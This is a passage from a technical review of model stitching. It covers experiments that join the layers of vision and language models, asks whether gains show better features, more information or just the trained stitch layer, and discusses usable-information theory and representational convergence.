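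The control could use a second copy of each model, trained separately on the same data, as an equally strong source, but training such copies just for this purpose would take a lot of compute.

### A simpler stitch layer and training without labels

A nonlinear stitch layer can transform representations in more complex ways than a linear one, so Mai and colleagues also tried a linear layer. For DINOv2 into SigLIP2, it reached only 26.1 percent at layer 2, about half of what the perceptron achieved. In the opposite direction, it reached 50.3 percent, compared with 53.8 for the perceptron, so the first result may not show that the early representations are related nonlinearly. From layer 6 onwards, the linear layer was never more than 4 points worse than the perceptron and was sometimes slightly better.

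The nonlinearity therefore isn't responsible for most of the success at later cuts, though it could still explain the small lead over the controls. At layer 22, the linear stitch of DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scores 69.6 percent, just below the 69.9 percent of DINOv2's self-stitch. That control uses a perceptron, however, and the paper gives no self-stitch results for linear layers.

Mai and colleagues also tried a stitch layer that can move information between patches, made by adding small trainable adjustments to one of the source's layers. It usually did worse than the perceptron. They suggest that stitching may benefit from some mismatch with the target's own activations.

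The more serious objection is that the stitch layer learns from the labels of the test task, which explains most of the gain over the intact models. Final feature matching without the second stage avoids this. Only the linear classifier on top then learns from labels, as it does for the intact models. The intact target is also the right baseline here, because a perfect self-stitch would leave it unchanged. These are the accuracies on fMoW:

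| Source and target | Intact target | Layer 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 46.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |

SigLIP2 is the stronger model by this measure, and stitching it into DINOv2 improves DINOv2 by 2.1 and 4.1 points at the last two cuts. Up to layer 14, it makes little difference or does harm, so the gain appears only where the stitched model is mostly SigLIP2. DINOv2 also improves SigLIP2 at some cuts, but the differences jump up and down with depth and may be largely noise.

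The supplement concludes that stitching a weaker source into a stronger target works better than the reverse, which seems to contradict the CLIP result. That conclusion holds for absolute accuracy, since DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scores higher at every cut. But a stitch layer trained to imitate its target will naturally end up near the target's accuracy. Relative to the intact target, the stronger source gives the largest gain.

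Mai and colleagues also trained the stitch layer without any images from the test task. They used 1.1 million general images from the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, and cut at layer 22. On fMoW, the stitch from SigLIP2 into DINOv2 scored 50.0 percent, slightly below the 50.8 percent it reached when trained on satellite images and 3.3 points above intact DINOv2. On the species images, it scored 77.7 percent after training on the general images and 75.5 percent after training on the task's own. The stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scored 53.8 percent on fMoW, about the same as intact SigLIP2.

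This is the paper's best evidence that a stronger pretrained source can improve a weaker target without adapting to the task. It would be more informative at layer 10 or 14, but the test with general images covers only layer 22.

Stitching also has a practical use in systems that answer questions about images. These systems sometimes run two vision models side by side, which doubles the computation per image. Mai and colleagues let CLIP and DINOv2 share their early layers and kept both sets of later layers. Sharing 14 layers preserved 84 percent of the second model's benefit with 39 percent extra computation, and sharing 22 preserved 45 percent with about 4 percent extra. The second model's full benefit was modest, between 1 and 3 points on the three parts of a standard question-answering test.

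### Language models joined by feature matching

The same kind of test is possible with language models. To test whether stronger sources help, the larger model must supply the early layers. Stitching a smaller model's early layers into a larger model instead shows whether the weaker representation is good enough for the stronger model.

Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments showed no gain from larger sources, tested both directions with affine stitch layers. The table gives their next-token losses on web text, where lower is better:

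| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small-to-large | Large-to-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six stitched models are worse than both of their parents, although GPT-2 small into medium practically equals GPT-2 small.

The smaller model's narrower activations are probably not the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues also mapped the larger model's activations down to the smaller model's size and back up, without running any of the smaller model's layers. For GPT-2 medium, this raised the loss only from 2.77 to 2.81, so most of the information its later layers need fits into the narrower space. GPT-2 small's later layers can't use that information, at least not in the form that feature matching produces.

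Probes trained on a small model can work on a large model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, each for one property of a text, and applied them to activations mapped down from Pythia 160M. Without retraining, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself. The mapped activations must therefore retain the information the probes use, but detecting a single property is much less demanding than predicting the next token.

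Most of the paper's other applications transfer something from a smaller model to a larger one. One transfers sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active only occasionally. Starting from a transferred autoencoder saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation needed to train one for the larger model to a high standard, though the transferred autoencoder wasn't good enough to use without further training.

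In the GPT-2 pair, features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to subject matter tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly to represent increasingly specific meanings. If so, many of a larger model's features would be useless to a smaller model's later layers.

### Language models trained on predictions

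Feature matching makes a gain unlikely, so the next step is to train the stitch layer on predictions. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) describes linear stitch layers trained on the next-token loss. The pairs include Pythia 410M with 1.4B, OPT 2.7B with 6.7B, and Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers. The stitched models write grammatical sentences, so their parts are compatible. But fluent samples don't show whether a larger source improves a smaller target. The paper also names the smaller model of each pair first, which suggests that the smaller model was stitched into the larger one.

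Researchers who stitch models to save computation often deliberately stitch from the less complex model into the more complex one. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) always do this in *KLAS*, a method for choosing where to cut the models, and cite the finding in *Stitchable Neural Networks* that this direction trains more stably.

Large-to-small stitching did produce a large gain in a small experiment by Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*. They ran the first 23 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, and passed the result to the last 13 layers of Qwen3-0.6B. Both models stayed frozen. On 231 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the accuracies were:

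| Model | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 111 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-0.6B | 149 | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 163 | 70.6% |

The 16-point gain over the smaller model is far too large to be chance, even with so few questions. The cut also doesn't fall just before the output. When Guan and colleagues applied the larger model's own output layer directly after layer 23, the next token matched the full model's for only 9 of 5,000 prompts.

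However, after fitting the stitch layer to the smaller model's activations by least squares, Guan and colleagues trained a nonlinear part of it to make the stitched model predict what Qwen3-8B predicts. The training questions came without correct answers, but the larger model's predictions serve much the same purpose as labels. Training the same stitch layer inside Qwen3-0.6B alone, on the same predictions, might also raise the accuracy well above 48 percent. Guan and colleagues, whose aim was to make the larger model faster, didn't run this control. They call their results preliminary and tested only one pair of models.

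### A larger model reads, a smaller one writes

In *BridgeKV* (Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), a larger model reads the prompt and a smaller model writes the answer. While a transformer reads a prompt, each layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the model looks up whenever it writes a new token. BridgeKV translates the larger model's stored keys and values into the smaller model's format. This tests whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's representation of a text, although it isn't a stitch at a single depth, because the smaller model keeps all its layers.

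The combination beat the smaller model in all 30 cases, which covered six pairs of Llama or Qwen models on five datasets. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 8.4 percent of the smaller model's score. The smaller models had already been adapted to each task with as many trainable parameters as the combination has. In 12 of the cases, both models stayed frozen while the translation layers were trained, so changes to the smaller model's weights can't explain those gains.

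The results on short answers are weaker evidence because the larger model also writes the first token of every answer. Answers in CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, average four tokens, and the first token may be the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. GovReport provides better evidence because the models summarise government reports in about 500 tokens, so the first token hardly matters. Four of the 12 cases with frozen models use this dataset, and the combination did better in all four, though the paper shows the size of these gains only in a plot.

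The translation layers were trained partly to match the smaller model's own stored vectors and partly to make the smaller model predict what the larger model predicts. As in the experiment with Qwen3-8B, some of the gain could come from imitating the larger model's predictions rather than from using its representation of the prompt. A control experiment could separate these effects by passing the smaller model's own keys and values through the same kind of layer and training that layer on the same predictions.

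BridgeKV also confirms two findings from the vision models about training. Training directly on the task gave scores of 24 to 28 on a test of questions about stories, compared with 65 when a first stage aligned the stored vectors. In a related comparison, a purely linear translation scored 64.4 and the best nonlinear one scored 67.0, so most of the translation is linear here too.

There seems to be no comparable work on training length. Nobody appears to have put the early layers of a fully trained language model into an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The Pythia models would suit this well because their developers published many training checkpoints of each model, all with the same width and depth.

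## What a gain in the weaker network shows

Stitching from stronger networks has improved weaker ones on small photographs, satellite images and question answering. Bansal and colleagues take such gains as a sign that better training produces better versions of the same representations. Two other explanations would also account for the gains, and most of the experiments can't rule out both.

### Three explanations and their predictions

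The better-features explanation is that both networks detect the same things, such as the outline of an ear, but the source detects them more reliably, so the target's later layers receive a cleaner version of their usual input.

The more-information explanation requires only that the source's activations contain more information about the correct label, in any form that a simple map can pass on to the target. The two networks need not share features. For example, if the source recognises cats by their fur and the target by their ears, a stitch layer can still turn the fur signal into activations that make the target answer "cat".

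According to the stitch-layer explanation, the gain comes entirely from adding a layer trained on the task, which improves the weaker network without help from the stronger one, for instance by adapting it to new images.

Swapping source and target helps to show whether a gain comes from the stitch layer. Such a gain could appear in both directions, but if the source has better features or more information, the swap should turn the gain into a loss. A self-stitch control is a more direct test, because it should match the whole gain if the stitch layer is responsible and only part of it otherwise.

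The depth of the cut is less decisive evidence about what causes a gain, because any better source network should produce one near the output. A gain from better features should already appear at the middle cuts. A gain from more information should grow with depth, since a simple map can pass the classes on more easily once they form separate clusters. Any gain from the stitch layer itself should depend on the layer's size and position, regardless of the source network.

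Feature matching mainly tests how closely the source can reproduce the target's activations. The match should be close if the source has better versions of the same features, and poor if the two networks share little beyond the label. A gain that comes from training the stitch layer on labels should disappear, because feature matching doesn't use labels.

On shifted data, such as photographs with altered textures, better features should keep their advantage as long as the cue the target network relies on still works. Information from another cue can start to hurt performance, and a stitch layer that has adapted to ordinary images may also fail.

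The first three rows of the table give these predictions, and the other rows give the results. A dash means the researchers reported no such test or the test doesn't apply.

| | Direction | Depth | Feature matching | Self-stitch control | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Better features** | Strong into weak only | From the middle cuts | Close match | Part of the gain | Gain persists |
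| **More information** | Strong into weak only | Grows with depth | Poor match | Part of the gain | Gain may vanish |
| **Stitch layer** | Either way | Same for any source | No gain | Whole gain | Gain may vanish |
| 25,000-image source, 10,000-image target | Weaker source falls behind | Sources differ from the middle | – | Curve for an equal source, no figures | – |
| Wide source, narrow target | Strong into weak only | – | – | – | – |
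| Colour source, digit target | Both ways | All cuts | – | 1.7 of 2.1 points at the first cut | – |
| Clustered noise, ImageNet target | – | From the third cut | – | – | – |
| Standard source, robust target (clean accuracy) | Strong into weak only | All cuts | Gain remains | Also gains, no figures | Robustness lost after the first cuts |
| SigLIP2 source, CLIP target | Both ways at layer 14, one way at 18 and 22 | From layer 6 | – | 13.2 of 26.8 points at layer 18 | – |
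| SigLIP2 source, DINOv2 target | Both ways at layer 22 | Layers 18 and 22 without labels | 4.1 points at layer 22 | 23.2 of 25.5 points at layer 22 | – |

The stitch layer accounts for most of the gain in the colour and digit networks and in DINOv2. It can't explain why SigLIP2 helps CLIP so much more than CLIP helps itself, or why a 25,000-image source does better than a 5,000-image one with the same kind of stitch layer. In those cases the source matters, but either better features or more information could explain the results about equally well.

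Feature matching and tests on shifted data could separate these two explanations, but Bansal and colleagues report neither for the experiments on data and width. The experiment that stitches a standard source into a robust target comes closest to a complete set of tests. The stitched network performs better on clean images but is less robust under attack, as one would expect if the source supplied information from fragile cues. However, the robust network also loses robustness when stitched to itself, so the stitch layer causes part of the loss.

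### A worked example

A small example shows why accuracy can't separate better features from more information. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target's later part reads a single number and answers +1 if it is above 0. Its own early layers supply the weak feature

$$x_{\text{weak}}=y+n$$

where n is standard normal noise. The answer is right whenever the noise doesn't push the number across zero, which happens with probability Φ(1), or 84.1 percent. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

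The strong source has two coordinates. The first, u, has variance 9 and is unrelated to the label. The second is

$$v=-(y+0.5\,n')$$

with n′ standard normal and independent of n. Passing v straight to the target would be disastrous, because its sign is reversed and the target would be right only 2.3 percent of the time. But a linear stitch layer can ignore u and negate v. The target then receives y + 0.5n′, and its accuracy rises to Φ(2), or 97.7 percent.

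CKA hardly registers this. The weak feature has variance 2, its covariance with v is −1, and the strong coordinates have variances 9 and 1.25. Linear CKA is therefore

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{(-1)^2}{2\,\sqrt{9^2+1.25^2}}\approx 0.055$$

CKA is low here mostly because of the irrelevant coordinate; without it, CKA would be 0.4. CKA can also be too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that raw CKA between unrelated representations rises when networks are wide compared with the number of test inputs.

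We can't tell from the calculation whether v is a sharper ear detector or a fur detector, because any cue with the same noise would give 97.7 percent. To see what could tell them apart, suppose the strong feature is a cleaner version of the weak one, so that the weak feature equals y + 0.5n′ plus extra noise with variance 0.75. The weak feature's total noise is the same as before, but the two features now share part of it. The table compares this case with a separate cue whose noise is independent.

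| | Cleaner version | Separate cue |
|---|---|---|
| Strong source in weak target | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Weak source in strong target | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Linear CKA | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| Variance of the weak feature explained by feature matching | 62.5% | 40% |
| Accuracy after feature matching | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Best accuracy from both features together | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Stitched accuracy once the separate cue no longer predicts the label | 97.7% | 50% |

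Accuracy is the same in both columns for either direction. Even feature matching produces the full gain with a separate cue, because the part of the weak feature it doesn't reproduce is only noise. In real networks the unmatched part usually includes something the target needs, which may be why the language models joined by feature matching got worse. How closely the features match is more informative than the resulting accuracy, but no obvious threshold between 40 and 62.5 percent would separate the two cases in practice.

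The last two rows suggest better tests. The first is to train a classifier on both representations together. If it beats the same kind of classifier trained on the stronger representation alone, the weaker representation contains information that the stronger one lacks. The second is to remove the correlation between a suspected cue and the label.

The invariance-aware test of Athanasiadis and colleagues would also work here. If the source responds to fur and the target to ears, the constructed inputs can have any ears or none, so the stitch layer can't learn a useful map from them. When they tried the test on networks that rely on different cues, they got very different similarity curves than with ordinary stitching, and they consider the new curves more intuitive.

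In the same example, the stitch layer can produce a gain by itself. Suppose the target's threshold is misplaced at 1. Its accuracy with the weak feature is then 73.9 percent, and a self-stitch that adds 1 to the feature restores it to 84.1 percent. Stitching in the strong source would appear to add about 24 points, but 10 of them come from correcting the threshold.

### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make precise what it means for a simple map to deliver information. Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information counts only what a chosen family of predictors V can extract. For a representation Z and label Y, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor f in the family can approach:

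$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

The information that Z₂ adds to Z₁, written $I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)$, is how much further this uncertainty drops when Z₂ is available as well as Z₁. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information to the other.

To connect this with stitching, they let Z₁ be the source's representation, Z₂ the target's own, and h₂ the target's later layers. The family V consists of h₂ and every composite of h₂ with an allowed stitch layer s. They then prove that

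$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \inf_{s}\text{CE}\big(h_2\circ s,\,Z_1\big)-\text{CE}\big(h_2,\,Z_2\big)\Big)$$

where CE is the average cross-entropy. The expression inside the brackets is the stitching penalty, measured in cross-entropy instead of errors. The maximum replaces every negative penalty with zero, so the definition treats a large gain exactly like a tie.

A successful stitch from strong to weak therefore satisfies only half of the definition. The other half requires the weak network's early layers to work in the strong network. Almudévar and Ortega illustrate this with two successive layers of one network. The first layer's output can always replace the second's, because the second layer itself converts one into the other. The reverse conversion fails if the second layer has discarded information that the task needs.

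In the worked example, the weak feature gives the strong target 84.1 percent accuracy instead of 97.7. As a practical score, Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched accuracy by the target's own accuracy in each direction and take the lower ratio, which is 0.86 here. In the other direction, where stitching raises accuracy, the ratio is 1.16, although they describe the score as lying between 0 and 1. By their definition, stitching that raises accuracy in one direction and lowers it in the other is evidence that the two networks are not functionally similar. This applies to the wide and narrow networks on CIFAR-10.

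A one-way success does establish an order. The source supplies at least as much usable information about the label as the target's own early layers do, given the target's later layers and the allowed stitch layers. Almudévar and Ortega go further in the unrestricted version of their theory. They claim that a perfect stitch into an optimal target shows that Z₁ contains everything Z₂ reveals about the label. Their proof infers this from

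$$H(Y\mid Z_1)\le H(Y\mid Z_2)$$

but the inference fails, because less uncertainty given Z₁ doesn't mean that Z₂ has nothing to add. In the worked example, the strong feature stitches perfectly into the weak target, yet the weak feature still raises the best possible accuracy from 97.7 to 98.7 percent. The restricted version avoids this contradiction only because no predictor in its family can read both representations at once.

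The same problem arises when stitching succeeds in both directions. Suppose one network detects ears and another detects tails, with independent noise half as large as the weak feature's. Either feature alone gives 97.7 percent accuracy, so each can replace the other without loss, but a classifier using both would reach 99.8 percent. Success in both directions therefore shows that the two networks have equal amounts of usable information, but not that they have the same information.

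Almudévar and Ortega also tested the account on 58 vision networks, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but large for many pairs. When one layer could reproduce another almost perfectly, stitching nearly always preserved accuracy. But it also often preserved accuracy between layers that reproduced each other poorly. All the networks were trained on labeled data. The researchers stitched convolutional networks only to each other and fully connected ones only to each other, so it's unclear how far the results apply to transformers.

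Almudévar and Ortega also compared stitching similarity on CIFAR-100's 100 categories and on the 20 broader categories that group them. For the same networks and layers, similarity was higher on the broader categories, with rare exceptions near the maximum. Bansal and colleagues found their gains on CIFAR-10, which has only ten broad categories, so networks that appear interchangeable there might differ on a finer task.

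### The same function with different representations

Usable information describes what stitching measures, but not how much freedom a network has to represent its inputs differently while giving the same answers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, answer that question exactly for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

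$$W_2W_1=\big(W_2Q^{-1}\big)\big(QW_1\big)$$

so one can transform the hidden representation and undo the change in the next layer. If the hidden layer has spare dimensions, it can also carry details of the input that the task doesn't need.

In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues used a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy, like species in a family tree. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly but arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, so the similarities between items contain no information about the hierarchy. They call such representations task-agnostic. In task-specific representations, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs are, although the whole arrangement can still be rotated or reflected.

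Braun and colleagues don't study stitching, but the algebra has a direct consequence for it. Take any two optimal solutions, with source weights W₁′ and W₂′ and target weights W₁ and W₂. The stitch layer

$$s=W_2^{+}\,W_2'$$

where W₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W₂, makes the composite reproduce the correct outputs on the training data. It reads off the source's answer and re-encodes it for the target. The penalty is zero even if the source's representation is an elephant. This is the more-information explanation in its purest form, and the successful stitches from clustered noise work in much the same way.

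A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, so a cut there corresponds to the last cut of a deep network. The result shows that success at a late cut means little, but it leaves open what success at the middle cuts means.

Feature matching has the same problem. Braun and colleagues measured how well one hidden representation linearly predicts another, the quantity that linear feature matching maximises. The result depended mostly on the type of representation, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic sources predicted other representations well, even those of networks with a different function, because they preserve more of the input. Predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one worked worst. A close match can therefore mean that the source has kept a lot of information about the image, including information it doesn't use.

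Braun and colleagues then asked what could push networks towards task-specific representations. Good performance on new data doesn't do it, and neither does resistance to random noise in the input, because both leave the hidden layer largely free. Resistance to noise in the weights does. If X contains the training inputs as columns, the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise is, up to constants,

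$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

so the best solutions have small hidden activations and small output weights. Among optimal solutions, this fixes all the similarities between the training inputs.

A partial check on a nonlinear network gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its activations for 1,024 images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The network's classifications stayed the same across the training set. In a separate test, they expanded networks in ways that leave every output unchanged, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weights. Most of the expanded networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

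If this carries over to deeper networks, higher accuracy alone wouldn't make representations converge. The training would also have to favour particular solutions. Braun and colleagues point out that gradient descent may do this by itself, since it tends to find solutions with small weights. Networks trained on different data or objectives might then agree partly because they share a training method. Resistance to random input noise also wouldn't be enough to explain why robust networks agree, though this result may not apply to them because adversarial attacks aren't random and real networks aren't linear.

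### Convergence across training regimes

A gain supports the claim that different training regimes lead to the same representations less strongly than it seems to. The experiments with more images and greater width show that the better network's early layers supply more usable information about ten categories. The weaker network would also have improved if the better network had found different cues, provided that the stitch layer could translate those cues.

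Stitching that works in both directions between equally good networks is more relevant to convergence, even though it produces no gain. The small CIFAR-10 experiment with SimCLR worked in both directions, so it is better evidence of convergence than the one-way ImageNet experiment. The robust pairings are stronger evidence still, because two robust networks also agree more than other pairs about which inputs look the same. The CLIP asymmetry instead shows that even the ranking of two networks can change with depth.

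*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks by checking whether each image had the same nearest neighbours in different networks, and found more agreement among networks that solved more tasks. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, and the paper cites stitching as further support. The strongest recent reply, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim about language and vision with far more data. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 0.008 with 15 million, so the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but not finer structure. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language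 models stayed much more similar, so the case for convergence within one kind of data still largely holds. One-way stitching can add to the case for convergence by showing that a weaker network can use a stronger one's representation, which a symmetric score can't show. But ranking a strong network above a weak one doesn't show that two strong networks are becoming alike, and a gain on a few broad categories fits the view of Koepke and colleagues equally well. A more direct test would stitch equally strong networks in both directions, at several levels of strength and on fine categories. If representations converge, the penalties at the middle cuts should shrink as both networks improve.
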